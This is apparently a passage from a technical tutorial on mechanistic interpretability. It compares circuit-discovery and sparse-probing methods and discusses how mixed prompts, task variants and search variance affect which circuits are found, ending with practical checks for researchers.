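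For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D, while the other prompt labels them W to Z and its second option is correct. Transplanting the position from the other prompt into the original should make the model answer "B", while transplanting the letter should make it answer "X", so the test can distinguish the two variables.

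The benchmark includes distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the vector, and a method that learns an on/off mask with supervision from the hypothesis. The mask can cover the vector's own entries, its principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. On the easier science questions, the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over layers, were as follows:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: letter | Gemma 2 2B: position | Llama 3.1 8B: letter | Llama 3.1 8B: position |
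|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 |
| Mask over vector entries | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 |
| Mask over principal components | 78 | 64 | 84 | 72 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 |

The mask over autoencoder features did worst in every column, which is surprising because the entries here belong to the residual stream, where the case for learned features is strongest. But Mueller and colleagues train the masks to make the transplants accurate, so a high score doesn't show that a few entries are enough, which a sparse probe would have to show.

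In the shared task, one team entered this track, with two methods. Arad and colleagues report significant gains from projecting the activations nonlinearly into a few dimensions. The two tracks use different scores, so neither shows whether a mask for a named variable would find a circuit better or worse than EAP-IG does.

### What a fair comparison would look like

None of these comparisons includes a k-sparse probe or circuit probing, so they don't show whether the neurons that best predict subject number form a more faithful or complete circuit than the ones ACDC would select.

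Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small would be a good task for comparing the methods. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so the researcher could let every method choose from the neurons of one layer while the rest of the model runs normally. ACDC would have to remove neurons instead of edges, which takes about 3,000 tests per layer, roughly a tenth of a full search over edges. Circuit probing can already select neurons in a single layer, and EAP-IG has a version that scores nodes.

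All the methods should get the same pairs of sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". ACDC would use them as clean and corrupted prompts, while the probes would use them as plural and singular examples. A carefully matched corrupted prompt gives ACDC much of the information that labels give a probe, so if the probes had thousands of labelled sentences and ACDC had fifty pairs, the results would partly reflect the difference in data.

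The researcher should compare circuits of equal size, for example with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 neurons, and report each size separately. A sparse probe takes the size as an input, but for ACDC and circuit probing she would adjust the threshold or penalty until the circuit was about the right size. She should make all these choices on validation prompts, without looking at a known circuit or the test results.

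For each set of neurons, she would test faithfulness by keeping only those neurons in the layer intact, and completeness by ablating the whole set and then subsets of it.

The choice of replacement for ablated neurons can favour some methods over others. ACDC chooses neurons by how much damage one kind of replacement does, so a test that uses the same kind favours ACDC over a probe, which never intervenes. This effect can be large. In the benchmark's tests on IOI in GPT-2 small, which used corrupted activations, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it had also searched with corrupted activations and 0.29 when it had searched with averages. A fair comparison would score every circuit twice, once with corrupted activations and once with a replacement that none of the methods used in its search.

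The test sentences should contain nouns and verbs that the search didn't use, and some should have a different structure. If the search used only prepositional phrases ("the keys to the cabinet"), the test could add relative clauses ("the keys that the man lost"). A method that relied on particular words or positions would then lose its advantage.

Random neurons from the same layer are the minimum control, preferably ones whose outputs are about as large as those of the selected neurons. Repeating each search on several samples of sentences would show whether it keeps choosing the same neurons. The researcher should also run every method on a scrambled copy of the model. A probe may still predict subject number there, because the word vectors already distinguish "key" from "keys". But the neurons it selects shouldn't restore the right verb, and if they do, the test is too easy.

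Finally, she should record how long each search takes. If a probe that ranks neurons by their difference in means found circuits as good as ACDC's, its speed would be a strong reason to start with it.

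## What happens when the hypothesis is wrong or too coarse?

Suppose a researcher guesses that a model computes whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose the verb. She could be wrong in three ways:

- The model doesn't compute subject number at all, and follows some other cue that happens to give the same answer in her sentences.
- The model computes a broader or narrower concept, such as whether the sentence contains any plural noun.
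- The model handles "the keys to the cabinet" by one mechanism and "the keys that the man lost" by another, so no single set of components explains the behaviour.

If a sparse probe doesn't beat a probe on randomly chosen neurons at any layer, the model probably doesn't represent the concept in a few neurons. A high score doesn't prove that it does, because a probe can decode a variable that the model never computes, as happened with $b^2$. Precision and recall can show that the hypothesised concept is broader or narrower than the one the neurons represent, but only if the dataset contains examples on which the two concepts differ.

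Separate mechanisms are harder to detect. Suppose a dataset has 50 plural subjects followed by a prepositional phrase and 50 followed by a relative clause. If one neuron fires on exactly the first 50 and another on exactly the other 50, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Each neuron seems to represent a narrower concept until the researcher scores the two sentence types separately. But if a single neuron represents number in both sentence types and different attention heads carry its signal to the verb, the probe scores perfectly on both. The difference is in later layers that the probe doesn't read, so only an intervention can reveal it.

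### Another sense of "hypothesis-driven"

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) calls existing circuit searches such as ACDC "hypothesis-driven" because they return one circuit for a whole dataset, on the untested assumption that the model handles every example in the same way. In sparse probing, the hypothesis is instead a stated guess about a concept. ACDC needs no such guess, so it is hypothesis-driven only in the first sense. A sparse probe fitted to a mixed dataset is hypothesis-driven in both senses, because it also returns one set of neurons for all the examples.

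To show what can go wrong, Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts ("10 + 50 =") with prompts from an unrelated task, entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama 3.1 8B with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. As before, a faithfulness of 1 means the kept edges match the full model, and 0 means they do no better than ablating everything.

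| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works for the other task, but the mixed search returned one circuit that works for both. A researcher who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. All three circuits had about the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contained less than half of the addition circuit. It was just as faithful on addition, so many of the addition circuit's edges were evidently unnecessary.

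Pooling prompts averages each edge's score across them, which can merge two common mechanisms and miss a rare one. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.5, which may well be enough to keep it, but an edge that scores 1 on only 5% of prompts averages 0.05, and the search will probably drop it.

Merging can occur even when the mixture is uneven. In GPT-2 small, a circuit from a mixture with 30% IOI prompts was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated IOI circuit. But with plain EAP, which is less accurate, two of nine task pairs didn't show merging. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, for example, scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

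### Variants of a single task

A more realistic worry is that prompts for the same task need different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, the other two being IOI and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. Some variants changed the wording or word order, some the number of items, and some the kind of name, such as "Person X" instead of "Mary". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. If $f(C_i,D_j)$ is the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, the shortfall is

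$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j).$$

They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor. To estimate the floor, they drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, measured how much the faithfulness of its circuit differed between them, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference that 95% of the repetitions stayed below, and for each pair they used the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

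| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the large failures was in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. The last-box circuit did at least as well on first-box questions as the first-box circuit. Rai and colleagues read one-way transfer as a sign that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. They treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the best evidence for distinct mechanisms.

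Of those seven, the switch from names to letters in IOI is the most convincing, because it failed both ways in all three models, with shortfalls of 0.08 to 0.27. Others are marginal. One entity-binding pair qualified with a shortfall of 0.059, just above the floor of 0.053.

The totals also mostly reflect one task, entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs. On the other tasks, 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways. The rule counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots always passes. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, nearly twice the model's own preference for the right answer, and still passed. The noise floor covers variation in the test prompts but not in the search. A second search on new prompts for the same variant would have returned a somewhat different circuit, and some of the smaller failures might have disappeared.

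### Grouping examples before the search

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the examples first and then runs an ordinary search on each group. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately for each example with EAP-IG.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per example.
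4. Group similar examples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Search for a circuit in each group.

In all three models, when the examples came from a mixture of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. This is a fairly easy test, since prompts for different tasks look nothing alike.

Within a task, the method mostly separated the variants in all seven two-way failures. All of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. However, different circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven cases, and random groups produced a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping wasn't consistently more informative than chance.

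Rai and colleagues also had to supply the number of groups for these within-task tests. Their automatic rule typically chose ten groups when there were only two or three variants. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number, so she should treat the groups as suggestions.

A clean split between groups doesn't prove that they need different explanations. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three. The circuits for the two kinds of sum had a Jaccard overlap (edges in both, divided by edges in either) of 0.36, yet both circuits scored 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. Rai and colleagues use this pair to illustrate one-way transfer, but by these scores each circuit did as well as the other on both kinds of sum.

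### Different circuits, same computation

Makou and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch systematically by varying only how common the words in a prompt are. In their main task, copying, the model reads five random words, a sixth, ten unrelated words, and the first five again, and should then supply the sixth. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

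The circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band had slightly higher Jaccard overlap than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, only about 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions.

To find out whether the remaining edges did anything special, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared. They added the edges that ACDC had selected for just one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others:

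$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average rise on the other conditions}}{\text{rise on the edges' own condition}}.$$

In the largest model, adding the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency was at least 81% in every model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03. So edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

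Much of the difference between circuits comes from variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found within a single band appeared in all three runs, but circuits from one run worked about as well on another run's prompts as on their own. When several routes lead to the same answer, small differences between prompts can determine which route ACDC keeps. Using the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, rather than only those in all five, recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable.

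They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in the last few layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, so they don't show that the model reached the answer in the same way.

A control experiment makes the main result more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The same search and tests, with criteria fixed in advance, then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated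 searches on the same rule, and transfer efficiency between rules was about −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, though two mechanisms in an ordinary language model may differ less.

The pattern also held for the choice between "is" and "are" after a distracting noun. Edges found only for nouns in one frequency band helped with the other bands 94% to 99% as much as with their own. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage for a circuit's own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

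### Where the two studies conflict

The two studies changed different things about the input, so both could be right. Makou and colleagues varied the words and kept the sentence pattern fixed. Rai and colleagues mostly varied the sentence pattern, the number of items or the position of the answer. A model could easily use the same mechanism for rare and common nouns but a different one for relative clauses.

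Makou and colleagues scored circuits mainly by counting right answers, while Rai and colleagues measured the size of the preference for the right answer. A transferred circuit that halves the logit difference but still favours the right answer every time would get a perfect accuracy score but a failing faithfulness score.

The conflict is over how to interpret low edge overlap, which Rai and colleagues count as supporting evidence for separate mechanisms. Both the copying results and Rai and colleagues' addition circuits show that it is poor evidence without a transfer test. In their data, median overlap is also nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55).

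One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the other circuits' edges. Rai and colleagues might well have read it as one mechanism containing another. The agreement task supports the size explanation, since circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger in that task and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

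Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of edges, so circuit size can't explain the one-way failures they found. Variation between searches could explain some of these failures. Repeating each search on several samples of prompts and recalculating the shortfalls would show how many of the 86 remain.

### Three sources of variation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three sources of variation: resampling the prompts, rephrasing them, and differences between individual prompts.

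Running the same search method on different prompts from one distribution can produce noticeably different circuits. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts into two halves, the circuits found from the two halves had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. If the circuits are the same size, each shares about 73% of its edges with the other.

Wu and colleagues trace part of this to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. The method multiplies the average gradient over $K$ steps by the total change in an edge's activation, as though the activation changed by the same amount at every step. Their alternative, CEAP, uses the actual change at each step. If $g^k$ is the gradient and $a^k$ the activation at step $k$, the scores are

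$$\text{EAP-IG}=\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k,\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 4 over two steps with gradients of 2 and 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 4 however the rise is divided between the steps. CEAP gives 6 if the activation rises by 3 and then 1, and 2 if it rises by 1 and then 3, because only the change during the first step affects the output.

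Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the output is a simple sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly. Real models aren't simple sums, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct circuit for them. But in tests on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness.

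Better scoring doesn't solve the problem of rephrasing. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, using several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

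The overlap within groups makes it unlikely that random variation in the search caused the split. But overlap alone can't show that the two groups compute something different, as the copying experiments demonstrate. Testing whether a circuit transfers between prompts is more informative. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that should have promoted plural verbs and patched it from one prompt into another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

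They tested the weight-sparse models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained on code, hoping that sparsity might force a model to use one circuit for all templates. In models with fewer non-zero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. This suggests that the models were reusing the same neurons for several purposes rather than merging the mechanisms for different templates.

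**Individual prompts.** Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit that is faithful on average can score extremely badly on single prompts, as the IOI circuit did. If $Q_G$ is how much the full model's preference changes between the corrupted and clean inputs, and $Q_C$ is the same change for the circuit, they define unfaithfulness as

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_C}{Q_G}\right|.$$

If the model's preference changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.3, $U$ is 0.4. If the model's changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but $U$ is 20. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores usually came from prompts on which the model's preference hardly changed, and that the raw gap $|Q_C-Q_G|$ tended to be smaller on those prompts. Reporting the raw gap as well prevents a few such prompts from making a reasonable circuit look broken.

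### Stable but wrong

Agreement across resamples shows that the result doesn't depend much on which prompts the researcher drew, but it can't reveal an error that every sample shares. If "cabinet" is always singular when "keys" is plural, every sample will support a probe that tracks the wrong noun. If every sample is half addition and half entity binding, every search can return the same merged circuit. HISP can also miss the same backup heads in every search.

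Instability is not proof of error either, since the copying circuits shared few edges between runs and still worked equally well.

### Practical checks

**Rival hypotheses.** The researcher should write down other concepts that could explain the same scores, and include sentences on which they disagree. For subject number, four sentence types are enough to separate some obvious rivals:

| Beginning of the sentence | Subject | Nearest noun | First noun | Any plural noun? |
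|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | singular | plural | yes |
| The key to the cabinets | singular | plural | singular | yes |
| Near the cabinet, the keys | plural | plural | singular | yes |
| Near the cabinets, the key | singular | singular | plural | yes |

The first two types don't separate the subject from the first noun, so a probe trained only on them might track either. After fitting the probe, she can patch the selected neurons and check which hypothesis correctly predicts how the verb changes.

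The researcher should hold out whole templates, not just individual sentences. She should fit a probe on each template and test it on all the others, then do the same with ablation. If the probe transfers but the effect of ablating its neurons doesn't, the neurons probably carry the same information in both templates while later layers use it differently.

**Repeated fits.** Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on fresh samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. Majority voting can fail when components are interchangeable. If three fits each select a different one of three duplicate neurons, the vote discards all three. Before dropping a neuron, the researcher should check whether it is highly correlated with the neurons that replaced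 it in other fits and, if so, ablate them together.

She should decide what result would make her abandon the hypothesis before she sees the held-out templates. The noise floor that Rai and colleagues use is a good start, but it should also include variation between fits. Suppose that in five fits on relative clauses, ablating the selected neurons lowers the preference for the right verb by 1.4 to 1.8 logits. She could then reject a shared mechanism if ablating neurons selected on prepositional phrases lowers it by less than 1.4 logits. She could also reject the claim that the model relies on the selected neurons at all if, on the original template, more than 5% of random sets of the same size do as much damage when ablated.

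She also needs to know that her test could have detected a difference if there was one. Makou and colleagues calculated that the smallest advantage their transfer test would reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. With only a few dozen sentences per template, she could miss much larger differences and wrongly conclude that one mechanism handles every template.
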